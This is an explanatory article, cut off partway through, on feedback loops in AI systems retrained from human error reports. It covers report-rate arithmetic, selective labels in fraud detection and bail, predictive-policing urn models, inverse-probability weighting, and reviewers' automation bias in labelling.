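# Feedback loops in AI systems that learn from human error reports

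## The loop and its parts

Many AI systems keep changing after their release, partly in response to complaints. A customer might press the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply, or a programmer might write to a company that its coding assistant has got worse. Both are error reports, records in which a person says that an output was wrong, should stop, or should be more common. The developer collects these reports and uses them to update the system by changing its weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour), its instructions, its memory or the filters around it.

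An AI system that learns from human error reports is part of a feedback loop because its outputs affect the data people later use to update or judge it. The outputs determine which errors exist and influence which ones people look at, recognise and bother to report. The reports are therefore evidence about the system that its own behaviour has partly shaped.

### One turn of the cycle

A chatbot that answers customers' billing questions might produce thousands of answers a day, some of them wrong. People inspect a fraction of these answers, as when a customer reads one closely or a paid checker goes through a batch. Anyone whose verdict is recorded counts as a reviewer. Reviewers recognise only some of the wrong answers they inspect, and report only some of those they recognise. Engineers use the reports to change the chatbot, which then answers the next day's questions.

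The engineers also have to judge whether the change helped, and much of their evidence comes from the same loop. They count complaints and run tests based on earlier ones. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends turning user-reported failures into test cases and calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start. It also describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. A test suite based only on user reports will have the same gaps.

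Developers rely on reports anyway, because people see failures that tests miss. In early August 2025, some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had deteriorated. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company at first had trouble telling these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. By late August they had become frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation, which uncovered three separate infrastructure bugs. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that its evaluations had not captured the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Reports also make cases easier to examine because, according to the same passage, privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that no user has reported as feedback.

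Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated product changes that affected different slices of traffic on different schedules. One was an instruction, added on April 16, to make the model less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it hurt coding quality. Anthropic withdrew it four days later and conceded that neither internal use nor its evals had initially reproduced the problems. Both accounts come from the company and concern complaints that proved right, since complaints that led nowhere would not have produced a postmortem.

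*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether language models revise flawed answers better when they see the user's complaint. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, the larger model resolved the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it, while the smaller model went from 26% to 53%. The measure favours revisions made with the complaint, because a judge model decided whether each revision had dealt with what the user said. The judge also agreed only weakly with human annotation on these conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a cleaner version of the experiment, the researchers planted known errors in good answers and simulated the complaints. The judge's agreement with human annotation rose to a kappa of 0.81, and feedback raised the smaller model's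 success rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

### What an update does

Supervised learning is the simplest way to train a model on reports. The developer collects pairs, each with an input x and a label y, the answer recorded as correct. For a spam filter, x is an email and y is "spam" or "not spam". The model computes a prediction f(x) for each input, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes systems that then use a threshold to turn the prediction into a decision. For example, a bank might grant a loan if the predicted chance of repayment exceeds some value. Retraining repeats the training procedure with new pairs, and an error report that contains the right answer supplies one. The algorithm treats every label as correct,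 so if a reviewer has approved a wrong answer, training moves the model's predictions towards that answer.

Many reports contain only a verdict, such as a thumbs-down or a preference for one of two replies. Developers can turn these verdicts into a reward signal, a number that represents how good an output was and is used to train the system. For some tasks, a program can compute this number directly. WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing AI shopping assistants, scores a purchase from 0 to 1 by how well the product matches the request in type, attributes, options and price. Most open-ended tasks have no such formula, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an output. The reward model can grade any number of outputs that no person has read, but it also applies the raters' habits to all of them, such as a preference for long answers.

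Reinforcement learning uses the reward signal to change the model's behaviour. In a typical version, the model produces several answers to the same question, the reward signal scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the others less so. The updated model then produces new answers, and the process repeats. The aim is to maximise expected reward, which is the average score over the answers the model would give. When the scores derive from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training is itself a small loop because the model learns from its own attempts, so an answer it never produces is never scored. A simpler hybrid runs supervised learning on only the attempts that some judge accepts.

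### Correcting and amplifying loops

An error shrinks from round to round in a correcting loop and grows in an amplifying loop. If each update multiplied the share of wrong answers by a fixed number g, a 5% share would fall to about 2.6% after three rounds at g = 0.8, or rise to about 8.6% after three rounds at g = 1.2. In real systems, g changes between rounds and differs by kind of error.

*Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop built at Intel that corrects errors without changing the model's weights. When a user writes that an answer was wrong and gives the right one, a language model rewrites the remark as a self-contained statement and stores it with the question. If a similar question comes up later, the system adds the statement to the material it answers from. On 30 trivia questions about recent events, the average score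 rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5, as graded by another language model. The researchers derived the test questions from material that already had feedback, so the gain is little evidence of how the system handles errors that nobody had corrected.

The same feedback loop can make a model better or worse. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model attempt 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, then trained it a little further each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. When the judge was WebShop's true score, the model's result on 50 held-out tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. In another condition, the judge was a separate model that read only the users' reactions. Two of the five runs in that condition reached 55 and 57 by day 14, but the other three dropped to between 0 and 3 after the first night and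 never recovered.

On that night, each of those three runs had learned from one to three failed attempts. In one, the model had bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying, and the judge took this as full approval. After learning from failures, the model failed more, and failed attempts made up at least 96% of everything these runs learned from. Kongsilp used simulated users and a tiny model, and only the runs without the true score got a second try at failed tasks, so the judge was not the only difference from the successful condition. The first-night pattern is harder to explain away. Of the 20 runs across three versions of the reaction-reading judge, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had learned nothing.

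Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) note in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that systems theory calls a reinforcing loop "positive" and a balancing one "negative", while other fields use these words for desirable and undesirable results. They also warn against equating amplification with runaway growth. A limit often stops an amplifying loop, as in Kongsilp's collapsed runs, where the score could not fall below zero. A balancing loop can overshoot and oscillate. In an example of this risk from Anthropic's guide, a team that tests only whether an assistant searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Getting the balance right in Claude's web search took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

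### Where this loop sits among others

Pagan and colleagues treat an automated decision as a chain. A person comes from some population and has real characteristics, and the system observes a few features of them. A model trained on past cases predicts an outcome, a decision follows, and the real outcome appears later. They distinguish five feedback loops by which link in the chain the decision affects.

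A sampling loop changes who uses the system. Speakers whose accent a voice assistant handles badly may stop using it, and it then receives no more recordings of people like them. An individual loop changes the people themselves, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions. A feature loop changes only the observed data about a person, such as a credit score that goes up when a borrower repays a loan. An outcome loop changes the result that the model predicts. For instance, a bank may charge a risky-looking borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The last type, the machine-learning model loop, affects the data that developers use to train or validate the model. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from people it lent money to, and crime-prediction software records crime only where police patrol.

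Learning from error reports belongs mainly to this last type. In the lending case, only an approved loan yields a new data point. With error reports, a case yields a data point only if someone inspects the answer, notices an error and files a report, and the system's answers influence whether that happens. Pagan and colleagues' definition requires this influence. If a developer collected and labelled cases by a procedure that ignored the system's outputs, the training set would still grow, but they would not count it as a loop of this kind.

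The gate affects evaluation as well as training. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025), feedback that enters the training data amplifies representation bias, meaning that the data resemble the full range of cases less and less. If feedback enters the test set, it reinforces evaluation bias, because the test then measures performance on an unrepresentative selection. The test can therefore leave out the cases on which the model fails.

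In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, such a gate delayed the correction of errors but did not prevent it. A recommender served 1,000 users in two groups, one on average more interested in a certain item than the other, and it gained new data only from users to whom it had recommended the item. Its prediction error soon approached zero for the more interested group. For the other group, the error stayed high much longer and fell only because random noise occasionally lifted a member over the threshold for a recommendation.

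Other loops can run alongside this one. Dissatisfied users may leave and stop filing reports, which is a sampling loop. Reviewers who come to trust the system may also judge its answers differently, which is an individual loop.

### From errors to reports

A simple identity connects the number of errors with the number of reports:

**report rate = e × s × n × f**

The share of all outputs that are wrong and get reported is e × s × n × f. The true error rate, e, is the share of all outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone noticed. The chance that someone inspects an error is s, the chance that they then notice it is n, and the chance that they then report it is f. Because each factor is conditional on the steps before it, the formula is exact even when the steps depend on one another. The product s × n × f is the reporting yield, the share of true errors that are reported. The formula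 excludes complaints about correct answers, which a developer has to filter out separately.

Suppose the billing chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 500 are wrong (e = 5%). Reviewers inspect 50 of these errors (s = 10%), notice 30 (n = 60%) and report 24 (f = 80%). The report rate is 0.24% of all answers, and the reporting yield is 4.8% of errors. The other 476 errors go unreported each day.

Chance also makes changes in the error rate harder to detect. If reports arrive independently of one another, a daily count that averages 24 will typically vary by about 5, the square root of 24. A rise in e from 5% to 6% adds 100 wrong answers a day but raises the expected count only to about 29, which chance alone could produce on a single day. A large AI company handles far higher volumes, but changes there may also affect only part of the traffic, and Anthropic twice had difficulty at first telling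 real faults from ordinary variation.

Suppose the developer updates the chatbot and the count then settles at 12 a day for weeks, too long to be due to chance. Several quite different changes would produce that number. In the table, s stays at 10% and f at 80%.

| What changed | e | n | Errors a day | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the update) | 5% | 60% | 500 | 24 |
| The chatbot errs half as often | 2.5% | 60% | 250 | 12 |
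| Reviewers notice half as many of the errors they inspect | 5% | 30% | 500 | 12 |
| Errors double and become much harder to notice | 10% | 15% | 1,000 | 12 |

Halving s or f would have the same effect on the count as halving n. A developer who sees complaints fall by half therefore cannot tell from the reports alone which factor changed.

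## Which errors get reported

In the billing example, every error had the same 10% chance of being inspected (s), and every noticed error had the same 80% chance of being reported (f). In practice, both chances vary by type of error. If a system selects which of its outputs people check, it also determines s, which can be zero for some errors.

### When the system decides what people check

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how fraud investigators at card companies work from a list generated by a model. Fixed rules block the most obviously suspicious payments. A model then estimates the probability of fraud for every payment that went through, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. They record each payment as genuine or fraudulent, and the company retrains the model on these verdicts, usually at the end of the day. The paper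 calls this the alert-feedback interaction. In its experiments, investigators could check 100 cards a day, and only about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent.

A fraud with a low score triggers no phone call. The company learns of it late, when the cardholder finds the payment on a statement and disputes it, or never learns of it at all. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, such as a month, the company labels it genuine and adds it to the training data. A fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed is therefore labeled genuine, and training on it lowers the scores of similar frauds.

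The company has two sets of labels with different flaws. The investigators' verdicts are recent, but they are few and cover only payments that looked risky. The delayed labels cover all payments, but shoppers and fraudsters may have changed their habits by the time the labels arrive. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on each set and averaged the two probabilities. They tested the method on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. In the 2014–2015 data, the top 100 cards on the daily list included an average of 37 compromised ones, compared with 25 when a single classifier was trained on both sets pooled, where the delayed labels greatly outnumber the verdicts.

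The researchers also trained a classifier on labels for every payment from the previous week, though no company could obtain those labels in time. It found only 30 compromised cards a day but was the best at ranking all payments by risk. The classifier that learned from the investigators' verdicts alone was the worst at this. The verdicts helped the system choose the next day's phone calls but were much less useful for learning about ordinary payments. If the historical labels came from the same process, the researchers' scoring also counted frauds that nobody had noticed as genuine payments.

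Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators might ignore further alerts after too many false alarms, so a less precise model can also lower s for the frauds it flags.

### Selective labels and one-sided feedback

Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a more general version of this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective when people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. For example, a judge finds out whether a defendant will come back to court only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. A model that predicts whether defendants will come back therefore has labels only for those who were released, and they are not a random sample.

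The judge may also have reacted to something missing from the data, such as the defendant's manner in court. Released and jailed defendants can then differ even when their files look identical. Error reports have the same problem. A customer who already knows roughly what the bill should be is more likely to catch a chatbot's mistake, but the chat log may not show that knowledge.

Learning theorists study a stricter version called "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem that Helmbold and colleagues published in 1992, in which a learner in a packaging plant looks at apples one by one and decides which to taste. The learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. In the formal version in *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner sees a case x in each round and predicts its true label y, which is 0 or 1. The learner sees y only if the prediction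 was 1.

This feedback is one-sided because it mostly reveals one kind of mistake. When a fraud model flags a genuine payment, an investigator soon corrects it, but when the model passes a fraudulent payment, nobody corrects it unless the cardholder complains. After long training on such feedback, a model can be very accurate on the payments it flags and still miss the same kind of fraud every day.

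Learning is still possible with one-sided feedback. Theorists call a problem learnable if the learner's share of mistakes approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules that is learnable when the learner sees every label, the easiest standard setting, is also learnable with one-sided feedback, even by a learner that makes no random choices. But such a learner must be able to taste an apple just to find out what it is like, which a fraud model cannot do if it always sends investigators to the 100 riskiest cards.

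### How patrols create crime records

Crime-prediction software has a similar gap in its data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses what happens as the records accumulate. In its simplest model, one officer patrols two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day, the police draw a ball, put it back, and send the officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers an incident there, the police add another ball of the same colour.

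Suppose a patrol is equally likely to find an incident in either district, but the records happen to start at 6 for A and 4 for B. The table covers three days on which the officer finds an incident. The middle column shows one possible run of the urn, and the right-hand column shows a cruder policy of always patrolling the district with more records.

| | Patrol drawn in proportion to records | Patrol always sent to the district with more records |
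|---|---|---|
| Start | A 6, B 4 (60% in A) | A 6, B 4 (60% in A) |
| Day 1 | A 7, B 4 (64%) | A 7, B 4 (64%) |
| Day 2 | A 8, B 4 (67%) | A 8, B 4 (67%) |
| Day 3 | A 8, B 5 (62%) | A 9, B 4 (69%) |

Under the cruder policy, A's lead keeps growing and B's count stays at 4. With the urn, A's lead persists on average. On the first day, A's share rises to 7/11 with probability 0.6 or falls to 6/11 with probability 0.4, which averages to the original 60%. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, and the share eventually settles. According to Ensign and colleagues, it settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. For counts of 6 and 4, only about one run in five ends within five percentage points of the correct 50%. More patrols do not help, because the police never compare the two districts on equal terms.

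The result is more extreme when the true rates differ. If a patrol finds an incident 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, then in the urn model B ends up with all the patrols with probability 1. This happens because B's balls multiply slightly faster than A's, and the advantage compounds.

That prediction describes an infinite future, and the drift towards it can be very slow. If both districts start with ten records and chance plays no part, B reaches 90% of the total only after hundreds of billions of recorded incidents. The drift is faster when the districts' incident rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have spent 56.7% of their time in the first district, but over 1,000 simulated days the allocation in the urn model moved towards sending them all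 there. The simulation gradually removed old records, but the results were similar without that feature.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If residents' reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run, much closer to the correct 56.7%. A second source of reports that does not depend on the system's choices can therefore remove most of the distortion. The calculation assumes that residents' reports are proportional to true crime rates and unaffected by police presence. But Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that crime reporting is noisy and skewed by area and type of crime.

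Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that accounts for how likely the officer was to patrol each district. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds an incident on 10% of days in each. The raw records then contain 90 incidents from A and 10 from B. If the police give each discovery in A a 90% chance of being discarded and each discovery in B a 10% chance, they keep about 9 from each district. Dividing the counts by the chance of a visit also works, since 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both equal 100. With this correction, the simulated urns converged to the true crime rates. When the researchers filtered the input to PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, in the same way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio but stayed noisy.

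The correction accounts only for unequal visits. If officers overlook more incidents in one district than in the other, the estimated crime rate will be wrong even if the visit probability is correct.

### Who files a report

Someone has to notice an error and then take the time to report it. Cardholders differ in how often they read their statements, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that disputing a payment involves paperwork that can cause long delays. Many people would rather put up with a small error than fill in a form. This is consistent with the observation in Anthropic's guide that user feedback tends to be about severe problems.

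People also have more reason to report some errors than others of the same size. Suppose the billing chatbot overstates 250 bills and understates 250, and customers notice 20 errors of each kind. If 16 of the overcharged customers complain but only 2 of the undercharged do, 16 of the 18 reports concern overcharging, although the errors were evenly split. An engineer who trusted the reports would adjust the chatbot towards lower figures and could make the understated bills worse.

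Silence can mean that an answer was right, that nobody read it, or that someone saw the mistake and did not report it. Card companies treat silence as approval after a fixed time. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, found that a version of this assumption can improve fraud detection. Each day they labelled 1,000 random unchecked payments as genuine and added them to the training data, which improved the precision of the top 100 alerts by 5.84%. Since about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, only about two of the 1,000 labels would have been wrong. For the billing chatbot, with its 5% error rate, the same assumption would approve nearly 50 wrong answers in every 1,000.

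To estimate an error rate from a count of reports, a developer needs to know both the number of outputs and the share of errors that users report. Suppose assistant X receives 40 complaints in a week and assistant Y receives 10. If X gave 200,000 answers and Y gave 10,000, the report rates are 0.02% and 0.1%, so Y receives five times as many complaints per answer. Y could still make fewer errors per answer. If X's users report 1% of its errors, and Y's users, who are accountants, report 10%, the true error rates are 2% for X and 1% for Y.

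A company cannot calculate the error rate from complaints alone, even among the answers that customers checked, because customers rarely report that an answer was correct. Fraud investigators, by contrast, record the genuine payments they check as well as the fraudulent ones, so the company knows what share of its alerts was right.

Drug-safety databases have had these problems for decades. They collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers about suspected side effects, generally without knowing how many people took each drug. After a warning or a news story, people may report reactions they would otherwise have ignored or blamed on something else. Specialists call this stimulated reporting, and it raises the number of reports even if the drug harms no more patients than before.

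Comparing shares of reports does not remove the effect. Suppose 20 of the chatbot's 100 weekly complaints concern invented late fees. A widely read post about the problem then doubles the chance that a customer reports such an error. Late-fee complaints rise to 40 and the total to 120, so their share goes from 20% to 33% even though the chatbot has not changed. The extra reports may all be accurate, and they give the engineers more examples to work with, but they are not evidence that the chatbot is inventing late fees more often.

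### Weighting by the chance of inspection

Ensign and colleagues' correction is a form of inverse-probability weighting, which survey statisticians developed for samples in which some people are more likely to appear than others. Suppose N answers exist, and let y be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Each answer has a known chance p of inspection. The estimate is:

**estimated error rate = (sum of y/p over the inspected answers) / N**

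An answer enters the sum with probability p and then contributes y/p. Its average contribution is p × y/p = y, the same as if someone inspected every answer, so the estimate equals the true error rate on average.

In the billing example, suppose the company pays checkers who recognise every error they see. They inspect half of the answers about refunds, which the company considers risky, and 2% of the routine ones.

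| Kind of answer | Answers | Wrong | Chance of inspection | Errors found | Weight (1/p) | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1,000 | 200 | 50% | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Routine | 9,000 | 300 | 2% | 6 | 50 | 300 |

The checkers read 680 answers and find 106 errors, an error rate of 15.6%. Weighting these errors gives an estimate of 500 in 10,000 answers, which is the correct rate of 5%. The table shows average results, and the estimate from a real sample would typically be off by about 120 errors. Each routine error counts 50 times, so finding seven of them instead of six would raise the estimate by 50. For training, a developer can multiply each inspected case's loss by the weight it has in the estimate.

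The method works only if p is correct. The company knows p for its paid checkers because it assigns their work. For customers' complaints, p would have to equal s × n × f, which depends on what customers read, know and feel like doing.

The estimate is also wrong when errors affect which answers get checked and the weights don't account for it. Suppose checkers still read half of the 1,000 refund answers, but now choose ones that look odd to them. They read 160 of the 200 wrong answers and 340 of the 800 correct ones. Giving each error they find a weight of 2 produces an estimate of 320 wrong refund answers instead of 200.

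Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried weighting the investigators' verdicts, and the alerts became less precise. They blame the close link between risk and selection. The riskiest payments were the most likely to get a phone call, so they received the lowest weights, and training played down the cases the alerts were meant to find. In a control experiment, they drew the labelled cases at random from payments above €500, so that selection depended only on the amount, and the same kind of weighting improved the classifier.

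Weighting cannot make up for cases that nobody inspects. Suppose the billing chatbot also gives 400 answers in a language that none of the checkers reads, and half of those answers are wrong. They have no chance of being inspected and 1/0 is undefined, so they add nothing to the sum. The estimate is still 500 errors, now out of 10,400 answers, or 4.8%. The actual number is 700, or 6.7%, and no calculation on the inspected answers would reveal the difference.

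Strict selection rules create many such gaps. The correction worked in the urn model because the officer could visit either district on any day. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' model, investigators check only the top 100 alerts, so a payment ranked far below them has almost no chance of being checked unless it shares a card with a higher-scoring one. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selection bias often fail with selective labels, even when no hidden factors influenced the decisions. For instance, if every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to stand in for those who were jailed.

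### Random inspection

Developers can correct for this by giving every case some chance of being checked. If the company hires someone who reads the missing language to check a random 2% of those answers, the checker will read about 8 and find about 4 errors. Each error is given a weight of 50, because one in 50 answers is checked, so the 4 errors represent the 200 that were missing. Developers can use these checks both to train the system and to measure its error rate.

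Helmbold and colleagues built the same idea into an apple-tasting algorithm called STAP, which randomly tastes some of the apples that the learner would have left alone. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies STAP to a learner that can either follow a quick rule of thumb or ask an expert. A classifier predicts when the two would disagree, and the learner then asks the expert. Without random checks, the learner would never discover when it had wrongly followed the rule. When some of the rule's answers were much more common than others, the researchers had to make the learner ask the expert more often than STAP prescribed.

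When errors are rare, random checks find few of them and take the place of checks that would find more. Carcillo and colleagues tested random checks on 12 million card payments over 60 days, with 100 checks a day. Using 5 of each day's checks on random payments gave significantly worse results than using all 100 on the riskiest ones. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, the 300 random checks over the whole period would be expected to find 0.6 frauds, so they gave the model almost no new examples of fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine.

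The balance is better for the billing chatbot, where 300 random checks would find about 15 errors. A 60-day test also captures little of one benefit of random checks, which can find new kinds of error in places where the model predicts no risk. Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier work in which sampling the cases with uncertain predictions worked better when changes occurred close to those cases, while random sampling worked better when changes occurred far from them.

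## How the system's answer influences the reviewer

In the billing example, the paid checkers recognised every mistake they read. Real checkers miss some, so inspection can fail to find errors even when every answer has a chance of being inspected. A checker's chance of noticing an error (n) depends partly on whether they see the system's answer before forming their own.

A customer asks a company's chatbot about a late fee, and it answers $15 when the fee under the contract is $12. A reviewer who works out the fee before seeing the chatbot's answer can catch the error. If the reviewer sees the answer first, they may find a $15 charge for something else in the contract and approve the answer. The company would then train the chatbot on $15 as the correct label, and a test that uses this label would count the same wrong answer as correct.

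### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. It leads to omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system missed it, and commission errors, in which they accept a false suggestion. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer a person sees, whatever its source. Both produce deference, in which the reviewer accepts the system's answer instead of judging independently.

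*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment that helps separate automation bias from anchoring. Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw a second opinion and could change their answer. When it disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time if it came from an AI and 11% of the time if it came from another person. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, participants switched 17% of the time. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, the rate was 32%. The belief that an AI had answered mattered more than the answers themselves, which points to automation bias. Anchoring on the suggestion cannot explain much here, because participants had already given their own answer.

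Reviewers miss some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for a valid figure, they caught only 31%.

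Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy did not fall. Some of them may have noticed an error but not reported it to save effort, which would lower f, the chance of reporting, rather than n. The feedback loop at Intel, which relies on users to supply the right answer, could lose reports in the same way.

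Workers who had expressed favourable views of AI in an earlier survey missed more errors than sceptical workers did. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor three wrong suggestions in a row at the start made a clear difference. Because every worker saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show how many errors they would have missed without them.

### Labels that move towards the model

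In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers tagged 200 quotations from New York community discussions about COVID-19 with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, while another group worked unassisted. Five people tagged each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

Without suggestions, the majority endorsed about 40% of GPT-4's themes. With suggestions, it endorsed 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones, which would change a health department's understanding of why people got vaccinated.

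The researchers then graded GPT-4 against each set of labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were identical in both cases. Llama, a model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same kind of comparison.

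The themes are open to interpretation, so the assisted labels may sometimes be better. The higher score isn't evidence that they are, because it would have risen whether the workers adopted good suggestions or bad ones.

Seeing the system's suggestions can also raise agreement among reviewers. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five workers endorsed rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Both Schroeder and colleagues and Beck and colleagues warn that people who have seen the same suggestion will agree more even if it is wrong, which is a problem because researchers often treat high agreement as a sign of reliable labels.

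A majority vote can lead to more wrong suggestions being accepted than if a single reviewer decided. If each of five reviewers independently has an 80% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, the majority accepts 94% of wrong suggestions. Voting reduces errors when each reviewer is usually right. If each independently makes mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no questions, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1%.

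### When the answer key favours the assistant

Even a medical diagnosis task may lack a neutral answer key. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an image classifier, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the classifier was right on 35 of the 50, judged by the labels in the public repository they came from.

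Assistance raised the students' accuracy, measured against the repository's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%. The classifier had learned from the same repository's labels on other images, so a student who followed it could match the repository's conventions more closely without getting better at recognising the disease.

A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the repository's labels. They rated 23 of the 50 as borderline. On the other 27, assistance raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main test. Most of the original benefit had come from the borderline images, where the classifier's answer led students to change 116 verdicts to match the repository's label and 26 to contradict it.

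The panel is not a perfect standard either. Its members often disagreed, and they tended to see more disease than the repository's graders did, so Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel was right and the repository wrong. On the 27 clear images, the repository's own labels also showed a small and uncertain gain, so most of the difference comes from leaving out the borderline cases. When the researchers kept all 50 images, the benefit almost disappeared if they counted the borderline ones as healthy, and was still too small to distinguish from chance if they counted them as diseased.

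### A model of copied errors

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how copied errors can build up when a company retrains its system on such labels. Let m be the system's true error rate. For each case, the reviewer copies the system's answer with probability a. Otherwise, the reviewer judges independently and is wrong at rate h. The share of wrong labels is then a·m + (1 − a)·h. Retraining adds a further error, g, because the system does not learn the labels perfectly. After one round, the error rate is:

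**m' = a·m + (1 − a)·h + g**

The model assumes that all error rates are small and that a, h and g stay constant. It also assumes that the reviewer and the system share no mistakes except the copied ones. The error rate settles when m' equals m, and solving for m gives:

**m\* = h + g/(1 − a)**

If h = 5% and g = 2%, the error rate settles at 7% when reviewers never copy (a = 0) and at 15% when they copy 80% of the time (a = 0.8). With copying, 80% of each round's error returns through the labels, so the 2 points that training adds become 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + ..., which sums to 10 points.

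The company cannot observe m directly, but it can count how often the reviewer and the system disagree. They disagree only when the reviewer judges independently and one of them makes a mistake, so the rate is about (1 − a)(m + h). In the table, the reviewers at first work without seeing the system's answers, and then the company begins to show them.

| | System's true error rate | Wrong labels | Measured disagreement |
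|---|---|---|---|
| Answers hidden | 7.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Answers shown, round 1 | 7.0% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Round 2 | 8.6% | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| Round 3 | 9.9% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Long run | 15.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% |

Disagreement falls from 12% to 2.4% before the system has changed. It then rises to 4% while the true error rate more than doubles. A manager who compared the first row with the last would think errors had fallen by two-thirds. In the long run, reviewers catch only 3 of every 15 errors, so n is 20%. They also reject one correct answer in every hundred outputs.

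In this model, some independent judgement is enough to stop the error rate from growing, though real retraining can fail to settle for other reasons. With a = 1, the error rate would rise by g every round for as long as the small-rate assumption held.

The model also treats all errors alike, whereas the workers in *Bias in the Loop* caught far more typing mistakes than misapplied rules. If reviewers copied typing mistakes 20% of the time and misapplied rules 70% of the time, with the same h and g for each, their rates would settle at 7.5% and 11.7%. Over time, a growing share of the system's remaining errors would be ones that people find hard to see.

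### Error amplification in a simulated hospital

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated a similar process with real hospital records in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They used about 31,000 cases, with 48 measurements for each, from MIMIC-IV, a database from an intensive care unit in Boston. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 to predict whether a patient would die within 48 hours. They then retrained the models on each later year's data and tested them on the following year's patients, up to 2019.

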